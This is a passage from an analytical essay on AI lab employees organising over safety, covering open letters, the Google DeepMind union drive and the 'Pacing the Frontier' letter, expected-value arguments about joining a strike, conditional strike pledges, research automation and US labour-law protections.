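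Their four demands, listed by VentureBeat, were about criticism rather than AI itself. They wanted companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also wanted staff to be free to raise such concerns in public if they protect trade secrets. The fourth demand was that companies not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

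OpenAI had already released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. In response to the letter, it said it had an anonymous hotline. That October, it published its policy on raising concerns. No large lab announced that it accepted all four demands.

Google DeepMind, where one of the thirteen worked, had still not met the first demand in 2026. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind that October, published an employment contract that barred staff from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn says in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the company now plans to amend existing contracts because of her campaign. If it does, Liguori will have won a concession from DeepMind that the thirteen did not win with their list of principles. Similarly, at OpenAI, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's documents had brought about most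 of the change before the letter appeared.

### Letters against the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees tried to help Anthropic, a competitor, with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Pentagon was threatening to punish it. The signatories asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. About 900 people had signed by early March, roughly 800 of them from Google.

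The signatories had noticed that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, and wrote that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. But they did not say what they would do if their leaders gave in. On 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained the same limits. After several days of criticism, he had the wording on domestic surveillance tightened and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The letter may have helped, though customers and commentators were also complaining.

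In April, Google signed the classified Pentagon deal that Alex Turner had tried to prevent. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. The contract includes staff's red lines, saying that the technology is not for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that Google has no right to veto what the government does with the technology, so Google cannot enforce those limits.

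More than 600 Google employees, about 0.3% of the workforce, signed a letter opposing the deal, compared with nearly 5% over Maven. Some employees may have kept quiet because they remembered the 2024 firings. Google also had more to lose by agreeing with them than in 2018. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for its refusal and told defence contractors to stop using its products, according to Mint.

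### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff have concluded that they need a permanent organisation. Their campaign began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. They want Google to restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Employees who refuse openly now take a personal risk, and this right would protect them under their terms of employment.

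In spring 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the union, which would mean agreeing to bargain with it. Only union members took part, and Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among employees generally, though some headlines said DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The union has not published its membership, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 London staff were trying to join. If 300 people had voted, 98% would be 294, less than a third of the roughly 1,000 people the union hopes to represent.

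In May, Google refused to recognise a union for DeepMind's UK staff. A spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google did agree to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented this as a historic first, but Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that the talks also delayed any attempt to force recognition.

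The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result Google would have to respect. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes John Chadfield of the CWU as saying that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December, Steinhorn said that the vote was coming soon, without giving a date, and that the union would represent 1,200 staff.

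Even a clear win might leave the main demands unmet. Employees told Steinhorn, whose article sides with the organisers, that managers argue a union can negotiate over things like hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes.

The organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly, but nobody has reported one taking place. Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. Acting on her own, she stopped working in April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, by using sick leave and holiday. She now thinks petitions were not enough and that staff "should have gone on strike this year", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

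DeepMind's researchers should be in a good position to bargain. Steinhorn reports that the company worries so much about losing staff that it has not laid anyone off for years. The organisers want to act before managers can claim that AI could replace the researchers.

In November another union, Prospect, won the right to hold meetings in Google's British offices and to contact about 7,000 employees there, though not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it had signed the agreement to comply with a new employment law, so the gain came more from legislation than from staff pressure.

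Most DeepMind organisers object to how people use AI that works as intended. One of them told Steinhorn that staff at American labs worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and thought this worry might be enough to start a union movement there.

### When the chief executive signs too

"Pacing the Frontier" drew support from more companies than any other letter described here. More than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen companies had signed it when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. By the next day, over 1,200 had signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace the automation of AI research.

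The signatories wanted the means to slow down later if it became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also made no threats, which is unsurprising because they included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab.

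OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic, which had proposed a collective slowdown in June, said it was "glad to see broad agreement" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. The signatories had not asked for a promise, so OpenAI did not break one by training the more powerful model it mentioned on the day Coxon resigned.

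The letter may still have been useful to employees. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started another lab, wrote beside his signature that it helped establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An engineer who had suspected for years that people at rival labs were worried too could now read their names, which made it safer for her to raise the subject with her manager or with a friend at another lab. The letter may have made it easier for staff to organise and speak out as they did after Coxon's resignation, though the Hugging Face attack had also frightened many of them.

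### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Irish Times reported that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is meant to last longer than a letter. It began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin announced it two days after Coxon resigned.

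Scott Alexander, who supports the effort, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the Coalition was already helping interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. He thinks a formal union is unnecessary because if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required.

Alexander suggests that such groups could demand, for example, that a lab admit outside evaluators by a particular date or publish how it divides its computing power. He also argues that they could help executives who mean what they say, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if somebody inside will protest when the company breaks it. OpenAI's Superalignment team might have had more success claiming its 20% of the company's computing power if several hundred colleagues had been ready to protest.

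These are Alexander's ideas, and the Coalition is not known to have made any of these demands. It has not said publicly how many members it has, how many of them still work at labs, who funds it or how it makes decisions. No lab has announced that it is negotiating with the Coalition or has changed anything at its request. Some secrecy is sensible for a group whose members could lose their jobs, but it also keeps managers and potential recruits from knowing how many people the group represents.

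### Threats, narrow demands and willing managers

Staff may have won these successes because managers believed they would leave, because the staff asked for something narrow, or because managers already agreed with them.

| What staff wanted | Credible threat to leave? | Narrow demand? | Did managers already agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End Google's Maven contract (2018) | Weak: about a dozen left | Yes | Some did | Won |
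| No warfare technology at Google (2018) | Weak | No | In part | Partly won, then lost in 2025 |
| Reinstate Altman (2023) | Strong | Yes | Senior executives did; the board did not | Won, except that one director stayed |
| "A Right to Warn" (2024) | None | Yes | In part | Partly won at OpenAI |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms (2026) | None | Yes | In part | Wording tightened at OpenAI; lost at Google |
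| DeepMind union and ethics demands (from 2025) | Untested | Mixed | No | Undecided |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | None | No | At OpenAI and Anthropic, yes | Statements of support |

Staff won their clearest victory after making the only strong threat, but one case cannot establish a pattern, especially since the demand was narrow and most senior executives wanted it too. A narrow demand was not enough by itself, since the staff who opposed the Pentagon's terms also asked for something quite specific and still lost at Google. When managers already agreed with them, staff easily got a friendly statement, but they might have got it without a letter.

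The three explanations fit together if managers weigh the cost of giving in against the cost of refusing. Let *q* be the chance, in the managers' eyes, that staff will carry out their threat, *L* the loss to the company if they do, and *c* the cost of giving in. Managers then have a reason to give in if

*qL* > *c*

A credible threat raises *q*, the chance managers give to staff carrying it out, and a narrow demand usually lowers *c*, what managers would lose by agreeing. If managers want the same thing as their staff, *c* is zero or less and staff don't need a threat. OpenAI's board faced an enormous *L*, the loss if staff left. If a mass departure would have wiped out the company's $86 billion value, even a 10% chance of one meant an expected loss of $8.6 billion, though a non-profit board had more than money to consider.

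The inequality may also explain why Google's concession did not last. To use invented figures for the engineers, suppose managers in 2018 saw a 5% chance that 200 more would leave over Maven, at a replacement cost of $1 million each. The expected loss was then $10 million, slightly more than the $9 million contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and the same threat would have been far too weak to make Google give that up. Not all of a contract's revenue is profit. But an employee who wins a promise that costs her company little should expect the company to reconsider if keeping it would mean losing much more money, unless staff can still put pressure on managers by then.

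Another protest at Google allows a fairer comparison, because the same people made several demands at once. In November 2018 about 20,000 staff walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees who complained of harassment into private arbitration, and the next year it dropped forced arbitration for all disputes with staff. It never granted the employee board seat they had also demanded. Since the same number of people protested for both, Google probably refused the board seat because its leaders would have had to give up more, letting staff influence decisions well beyond how legal disputes were handled.

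Most of what safety-minded employees want is expensive. A lab can publish a policy on raising concerns for almost nothing, but delaying its best model by three months could cost it billions and perhaps let a competitor overtake it. Staff who ask for such a delay will need either a much stronger threat than a petition or managers who already want one and need an excuse. DeepMind's organisers may find out how strong a threat has to be. If they win their ballot and Google refuses to discuss its military contracts, they will have to decide whether enough staff are willing to stop working on Gemini.

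## What one more striker adds

Suppose staff at a lab call a strike to delay a model they consider unsafe. A researcher who supports them still has to decide whether to take part, and she may think that her own choice changes nothing. Her argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The strike will succeed only if enough people join.
2. Either enough of her colleagues will join without her, or too few will.
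3. If enough will, the strike succeeds whatever she does.
4. If too few will, it fails whatever she does.
5. Joining will cost her pay and perhaps her job.
6. So she should keep working.

The fourth premise is false in one case, when the strike is exactly one person short without her. She is then pivotal, because the strike succeeds only if she joins. But she may think this case too unlikely to worry about, and her colleagues can all reason the same way. So a hundred researchers who want a strike to succeed could each decide to keep working.

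### Miners on a platform

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) identified several mistakes in this kind of reasoning. One is to credit each participant with an equal share of what the group achieves. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can raise them in a lift by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If she joins, her equal share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the lift would rise without her, so joining saves no one and lets the other ten die.

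In a second version, only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. If she leaves, all hundred miners die, so she does more good by staying, even though her equal share of the miners is only 25. Parfit concluded that she should ignore shares and compare what happens if she joins with what happens if she doesn't. By the same test, a researcher should join the strike if it would fail without her, even if she could do a fair amount of good alone. If it would succeed without her, she should do something more useful if she can, such as checking the lab's agents for dangerous behaviour.

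This test seems to excuse too much when a group has more members than it needs. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither man made the outcome worse. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, an act can be right because it belongs to a set that together helps people. If 70 researchers strike when 50 would have been enough, each can say that she helped to win, although the strike would have succeeded without her.

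Parfit later changed his mind. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) admitted that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody needs to appeal to what a group does together. He now thought each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what she has reason to believe about the others. If acting is no burden and there is any chance that enough others will act, she should act too. But if voting is a burden and too few people vote, each extra voter makes things slightly worse. On this later view, a striker has to estimate the strike's chances, because an extra striker in a hopeless strike gives up her pay for nothing.

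### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers it would struggle to replace, and a strike needs 50 of them. One researcher is pivotal only if exactly 49 of the other 99 join. If each of the 99 joins with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of that is

*C*(99, 49) × *p*⁴⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

where *C*(99, 49) is the number of ways of choosing 49 people from 99. The result is about 8% if *p* is 0.5, and about 0.002% if *p* is 0.3.

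Whether she should join depends on what the strike would achieve and what joining would cost her. Suppose that winning would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that striking would cost her $250,000 in pay and shares, which she would otherwise have given to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Her donation would have saved 50 lives.

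| Chance that each colleague joins (*p*) | Chance that the strike succeeds without her | Chance that she is pivotal | Expected lives saved if she joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 1.3% | 103 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 637 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.9% | 69 |
| 0.7 | 99.998% | 0.0009% | 0.07 |

On these figures, striking does more good than donating if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and less if it is 0.3 or 0.7. If she would have spent the $250,000 on herself, even 0.17 of a life might be worth more than what she gives up.

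Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore a chance as small as her 0.002% when the stakes are very high. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million risk. With many reactors, each containing many parts that could fail, they would soon have a catastrophe. He also used a rough estimate that an American in a large, closely divided state had a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so voting was worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gave up to vote.

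The calculation also depends heavily on how many strikers it takes to make the lab negotiate. If Alexander is right that a dozen top researchers could do it, and each of the other 99 has only a 10% chance of joining, the hundredth has about a 12% chance of being pivotal. Organisers may therefore do better by finding a few people the lab needs than by recruiting widely.

### How much does she know about her colleagues?

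Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, used expected value to answer people who say their own purchases don't matter. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order, which would make 25 more chickens suffer. In expectation, her purchase therefore causes one chicken's suffering.

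Kagan assumed that the shopper knew nothing special about how many other people would buy chickens. If the researcher were equally ignorant, she would treat every number of other strikers from 0 to 99 as equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal would be 1 in 100, so striking would save 80 lives in expectation.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) objected that people usually know more than this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this has almost no chance of making Richard print more, because sales never get close to the tipping point. For Budolfson, the distance between the expected number and the tipping point matters much more than how many people are involved. In the strike, a *p* of 0.3 means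 that about 30 people will probably join, which is 20 too few.

An employee probably knows more about her colleagues than Kagan's shopper knows about other customers, but less than Richard's customer knows about T-shirts, because nobody has years of records on strikes at AI labs. If she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, her chance of being pivotal is about 4%. That is half what it would be if she were sure *p* was 0.5, but more than a thousand times what it would be if she were sure *p* was 0.3. So she can dismiss her own contribution only if she is quite sure that a strike will fail.

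She may also be unsure how many strikers the lab could withstand. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 21 to 70, her chance of being pivotal is about 2% whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.5. Not knowing the number makes joining much more worthwhile when *p* is 0.3 and less worthwhile when it is 0.5. McBride (2004) found a similar pattern in a model of people paying towards a shared benefit that they get only if they collect enough. Greater uncertainty about the required amount increased contributions when the benefit was large enough and reduced them when it was small. In his experiment, people contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, though they didn't simply maximise their expected earnings.

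The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) questions how much Budolfson's objection shows. It argues that the best reasons for thinking that one person shouldn't bother are equally reasons for the group not to bother. If only 30 researchers will ever strike and the lab can manage without them, all 30 would be wasting their time, so what each should do doesn't conflict with what they should do together. But the whole group of 100 could still win, so someone who could persuade 20 more people has a good reason to try before anyone strikes.

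### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome without being pivotal. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a voter who believes she is making progress towards Hillary Clinton's election without imagining that her vote will decide it. Nefsky thinks the voter is right. On her view, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still not happen partly because too few people act that way. A researcher who joins a strike while it might still fall short for this reason can therefore help it, even if it turns out to have more strikers than it needed.

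Nefsky (2023) does not think taking part is enough by itself. In an example from *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, three people try to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 note, one a $10 note, and the third a quarter. The two notes buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The third person has little reason to put it in, although doing so would make him one of the people who paid.

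Nefsky also objects to Kutz's account of taking part in a group, and her objection applies to strikes too. Telling a researcher to do her part won't convince her if she thinks her absence would be useless to the strike, because she can't see how staying at home would be a part of it. If the point is only to show solidarity, she could show it by holding up a banner, without losing her salary. Nefsky does not deny that solidarity or fairness matters, but she thinks people need to see how striking could help before these reasons have much force.

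Nefsky's account explains why the researcher has some reason to strike, but not how strong that reason is. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo criticises the view that someone can have a reason to do something because it helps, even when it makes no difference. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) accept much of Nefsky's case against mere participation. But they argue that a person's reason to join should be stronger the more good she can expect to do. Otherwise she can't choose between striking, campaigning for a law and helping to organise a union. They think people should spend more time on labour organising and less on arguing with hostile strangers online. A researcher can therefore accept Nefsky's idea of helping and still need numbers like those in the table.

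### Colleagues influence one another

The table assumes that each researcher decides independently, but they all hear the same news. Suppose that next month a test will either frighten everyone or reassure them, with equal probability. If it frightens them, each has a 70% chance of striking, and if it reassures them, each has a 30% chance. Each researcher's overall chance of striking is still 50%, but probably either a large majority will strike or far too few will. The chance that exactly 49 others join falls from 8% to about 0.002%.

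A striker can also matter more if her colleagues follow her. Suppose two colleagues will strike only if she does, and each of the other 97 has a 50% chance of joining. The strike now depends on her if 47, 48 or 49 of the 97 join, which happens about 24% of the time. A respected team leader may have more than two followers.

People can also wait to see what others do. *Leading by Example Among Equals* (Konuray Mutluer, 2024) models a movement whose supporters decide one after another whether to join. They all want it to succeed but would rather leave the burden to others. Someone who joins early can show the rest that success is possible, but she takes a bigger risk and knows less than a late joiner, who may see that the movement can succeed without her. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff watched most of their colleagues sign the letter demanding Altman's return, so the last few hundred signers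 were hardly deciding independently.

### Promising to strike only if others do

A conditional pledge removes much of this risk. Each researcher promises to strike only if at least 50 people in total have made the same promise. Someone both sides trust, such as an outside lawyer, could keep the list and reveal the names only once there are 50.

If a researcher signs, she has the same chance of being pivotal as before, but she loses pay only if the strike goes ahead. Here *p* is now the chance that each colleague signs. With *p* at 0.3, the list has only about a 0.004% chance of reaching 50, so her expected cost falls from $250,000 to about $9, while her expected benefit is still 0.17 of a life. If the list does reach 50 with *p* that low, it has probably only just done so, and there is a 58% chance that it would have fallen short without her signature. The strike's poor prospects are therefore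 little reason for her to refuse to sign, though they are a good reason not to walk out alone.

If *p* is 0.5, the pledge saves her less. The list has a 58% chance of reaching 50 signatures if she signs, so her expected cost is about $145,000. But the pledge may also raise *p*, because some people who would never risk striking alone will promise to strike with 49 others.

Parfit's draft explains why the decision to sign matters morally. In one version of his shooting example, two men agree to shoot someone together, and neither would shoot without the other's agreement. When they fire, either man could say that the victim would have died anyway, but neither could say this when they agreed. Researchers who sign a conditional pledge are in the same position, though for a good purpose, and they make the choice that matters when they sign, before anyone stops work.

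Some people will sign and then back out. If each signatory has a 90% chance of striking, a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures has about a 0.5% chance of producing 50 strikers. If it takes effect at 60, the chance is about 97%. Organisers should therefore set the threshold above the number of strikers they need, though they might then call off a strike that 55 reliable people could have won.

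They can also reduce what each striker loses. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a forum post, lists protections that unions already negotiate, such as strike funds and shares that staff continue to earn during a strike. Immigration clauses could help employees whose visas depend on their jobs. Each protection would make it easier for people to keep a sincere promise.

### What would stop?

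Striking researchers would immediately stop choosing experiments, explaining surprising results and deciding what to build next. But customers could still use existing models, and a few engineers could keep a training run going for weeks. AI agents could write code and carry out experiments that the strikers had already planned.

The rough model used earlier for resignations can also be used to estimate how much a strike would delay a lab. Suppose the lab has 1,000 researchers, and the 100 who are hard to replace each contribute as much as twenty average colleagues. If 50 of those 100 stopped work, the lab would slow by about 10%, so a three-month strike would delay it by about nine days. If all 100 stopped, the lab would slow by about a quarter, and a strike of the same length would delay it by a little over three weeks.

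These figures may be too low for a well-timed strike. The model assumes that the remaining staff can share the work, but they may be unable to launch a large training run if only the strikers know how to keep it stable. The figures may be too high if managers already have a long queue of useful experiments. In either case, a few days' delay alone is unlikely to be worth the risk of a strike. Most of the strike's value would come from the concessions managers made to end it.

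In *Stop pushing the bus*, a forum discussion, one participant objects that a researcher who refuses to work on capabilities until safety catches up isn't really on strike, because her employer has nothing to offer that would bring her back. If she instead demands that outside evaluators test the next model before its release, managers can agree and she can return.

The puzzle about pivotal strikers applies mainly to strikes with demands, since managers may give in only when enough people join. Someone who refuses capabilities work without making a demand slows the lab's progress a little, however many others refuse. Parfit gives a similar example, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men. Each giver adds only a thousandth of a pint to each man's share, but a full pint in total.

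Strikers would also have to decide which safety work should continue. Hospital doctors on strike usually keep emergency care running, and a lab's strikers could likewise leave enough people at work to monitor its agents and respond to accidents. They would lose little bargaining power by doing this if their demand concerned the next model, and they would avoid making current models more dangerous.

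How much a strike at the leading lab slows the whole industry depends on how far behind its closest competitor is. If the lab loses nine days and the competitor is three months behind, the most advanced models arrive about nine days later. If the competitor is only two days behind, they arrive about two days later, and the competitor takes the lead.

### Could automation end their leverage?

Alexander urges AI staff to organise soon because recursive self-improvement could start making them obsolete "as soon as next year" (2027). *AI worker power is near its peak*, an article on the website Obsolete, similarly calls researchers an irreplaceable part of training better models and warns that if they automate their own work, "your leverage goes away first, then ours".

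Anthropic's own figures give this some support. The company says Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code. In September 2026 it also said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. But two measurements are a very weak basis for a forecast, and progress could speed up or stall.

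Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's figure for code measures how much Claude wrote, not how much the code improved the next model. No one has shown that the eightfold rise in its engineers' daily code output made the company's progress eight times as fast.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, later than Alexander's earliest date, though it could miss or beat that target.

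Researchers could gain bargaining power before they lose it. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project, and the lab needs people for the other 20%. A strike by those people would still stop the project. It may set the lab back more than before, because each day's delay now holds up much more work. Their leverage would fall sharply only once AI could do the remaining work reasonably well.

Automation could weaken a strike earlier by reducing how many people the lab needs. If managers could keep going with any 10 of the 100 researchers, it would take 91 strikers to stop them. Managers could offer 10 people very large bonuses to keep working. They would also have reason to prolong negotiations if they expected to need fewer people each month.

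Alexander could be right about 2027, but the labs' figures do not establish it. They do give staff reason to write a pledge before they need one, and to be wary of a promise that managers could withdraw once AI had replaced the people who won it. Staff might do better to ask for something harder to undo, such as outside evaluators who can publish their findings.

### When the careful lab strikes first

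Strikes over AI safety are most likely where staff are most worried, which may be at the most careful lab. If work stops there but continues at rival labs, a less careful one could take the lead. In the earlier example of two labs, the chance of catastrophe was 15% if the careful lab led and 20% if the careless one did. If a strike at the careful lab made the careless one 10 percentage points more likely to lead, it would add half a percentage point to the risk, or 40 million expected deaths, which the strike's benefits would have to outweigh.

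Some demands don't slow a lab down. Staff at the careful lab could strike for outside evaluators, or for a public record of how much computing power goes to safety research, without asking the company to give up its lead. But if managers refused, the strike itself would still delay the lab's work.

One remedy is a pact between staff at rival labs. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that workers in different companies and countries could organise strikes or slowdowns that affect several firms at once. Alexander's idea of a joint refusal by OpenAI and Anthropic staff is narrower, because it covers only models with less readable reasoning.

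The pact could be a conditional pledge with two lists, which takes effect only when both are long enough. Each signature is then less likely to decide whether a strike happens. If a researcher has an 8% chance of completing the list at her own lab, and the other lab has a 50% chance of completing its list, she has a 4% chance of making the joint strike happen. Signing is still more worthwhile than joining a strike at one lab if the joint strike would do more than twice as much good. That seems likely when a strike at one lab would mostly help its rival.

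But staff at the less careful lab may never collect enough signatures. If each of its 100 key researchers has only a 30% chance of signing, the pact almost certainly won't take effect, however worried people are at the other lab. Organisers could lower the number needed at the reluctant lab, or start with a demand that its staff find easier to support, such as refusing to work on one dangerous design rather than stopping all capabilities work.

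Each group would also need to know that the other was keeping its promise. Even when a hundred people have visibly stopped coming to work, outsiders can't easily tell whether a secret project has continued without them. Since the October dismissals, OpenAI's staff may be afraid to discuss such projects with a rival's employees. The law may also restrict some pacts.

Money could also divide them. If Anthropic's staff stopped work and OpenAI's did not, Anthropic would fall behind and OpenAI employees' shares might rise in value. If both groups struck, either company could try to settle first and bring its staff back. A pact would therefore need to require everyone to stay out until both companies had accepted the demand, and the strike fund would have to support people at the company that held out longer.

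Alexander admits that even if a pact between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped both labs from building a design, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it. Extending the pact to DeepSeek would be very difficult, because China permits only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Alexander hopes that other companies or governments would adopt the pact as a standard. If they did not, it would delay dangerous work only until the remaining labs caught up.

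## What the law protects

Employees who plan a strike or a pact need to know whether their lab could fire them for it. In the United States, that depends mainly on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces at most private companies. In his Astral Codex Ten post on unionising, Scott Alexander argues that AI staff can get the legal rights they need without a recognised union. Much of what he says about the law is right, but he does not mention that the Act excludes supervisors, or that the courts have excluded managers too. The Act may therefore not protect many of the senior researchers his plan relies on.

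### Two people are enough

Section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act*, as published by the NLRB, lets employees join unions, bargain collectively and take part in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity means employees acting together, or on one another's behalf, over their working conditions.

Alexander says it would be enough for two employees to stand behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union". Two is enough, but they would also need a grievance about their work. The NLRB's *Employee Rights* explains that one person can be enough if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to get them to act together. A researcher who asks three colleagues to complain with her about understaffing has probably begun concerted activity, while one who refuses a task purely because of her own conscience has not.

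The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). On 5 January 1959, the temperature outside a Baltimore machine shop peaked at about −6°C, and the shop's main furnace had broken down overnight. Seven of the eight machinists on the day shift, who had no union, went home together, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court sided with the machinists, holding that staff need not make a specific demand before walking out and that a company rule against leaving work does not override the National Labor Relations Act. The law also does not require a walkout to be wise, so it made no difference that the company was already repairing the furnace.

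The machinists won reinstatement and back pay nearly three and a half years after the company fired them. Alexander says he would welcome even borderline-legal action by AI staff, partly because a court case might last longer than it takes to build AGI. But a slow case also hurts a researcher trying to get her job back. She has six months to file a charge with the NLRB. By the time she wins, the model she objected to may be several versions out of date. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases.

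Alexander suggests the name "OpenAI Research Council" for staff who find the word "union" too adversarial. The name makes no legal difference, because under the Act any group is a labour organisation if employees take part in it and it deals with their employer over working conditions. The Act also forbids employers, even sympathetic ones, to run or fund such a group.

### Who the Act leaves out

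Under the Act, a supervisor is someone who can use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, assign, reward or discipline other employees, among other powers. Having one of these powers is enough, and so is being able to recommend such actions if the company usually follows the recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* notes that job titles do not determine who is a supervisor. A "research lead" who only suggests experiments may be an ordinary employee, while a "member of technical staff" whose opinion usually decides who gets promoted may be a supervisor. In a 2006 case about hospital nurses, the Board said someone could be a supervisor even if she spent only 10% to 15% of her time supervising.

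The exclusion of managers comes from the Supreme Court, which in 1974 defined them as people who make or carry out company policy using their own discretion. In 1980 it ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they decided which courses to teach, how to grade students and whom to admit. A researcher who helps decide which model her lab trains next could similarly count as a manager. One who only uses expert judgement in her own experiments does not, since the Act expressly covers professional employees.

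This is a problem for Alexander's suggestion that a dozen top researchers could make a lab negotiate. The people a lab most needs to keep are often the ones who run teams and shape its plans. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both lead research at Anthropic, so they may well be supervisors or managers, although outsiders do not know exactly what powers they have. Supervisors and managers can join a union, but the Act would not stop their lab from firing them for it. A narrow exception protects supervisors whom the company punishes for refusing to break the Act, for instance by refusing to fire an organiser.

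Ordinary researchers therefore have more legal protection but less bargaining power. Alexander replies, in effect, that researchers who are hard to replace don't need the law because no lab would want to fire dozens of them. That may be true of a large group acting together, but it is less reassuring for the two or three senior people who start organising before anyone else has joined. Independent contractors have no protection under the Act either.

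### What counts as a working condition

Employees may campaign for things their own employer does not control. In 1974, officers of a union at a Texas paper mill wanted to hand out a newsletter in their free time. In it, the union asked staff to write to legislators about a labour law and criticised President Nixon's veto of a higher minimum wage, although everyone at the mill already earned more than that. The company refused because it thought these subjects were unrelated to its dealings with the union. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employees, holding that the National Labor Relations Act protects appeals to legislators on behalf of employees' interests, as well as support for people who work for other employers.

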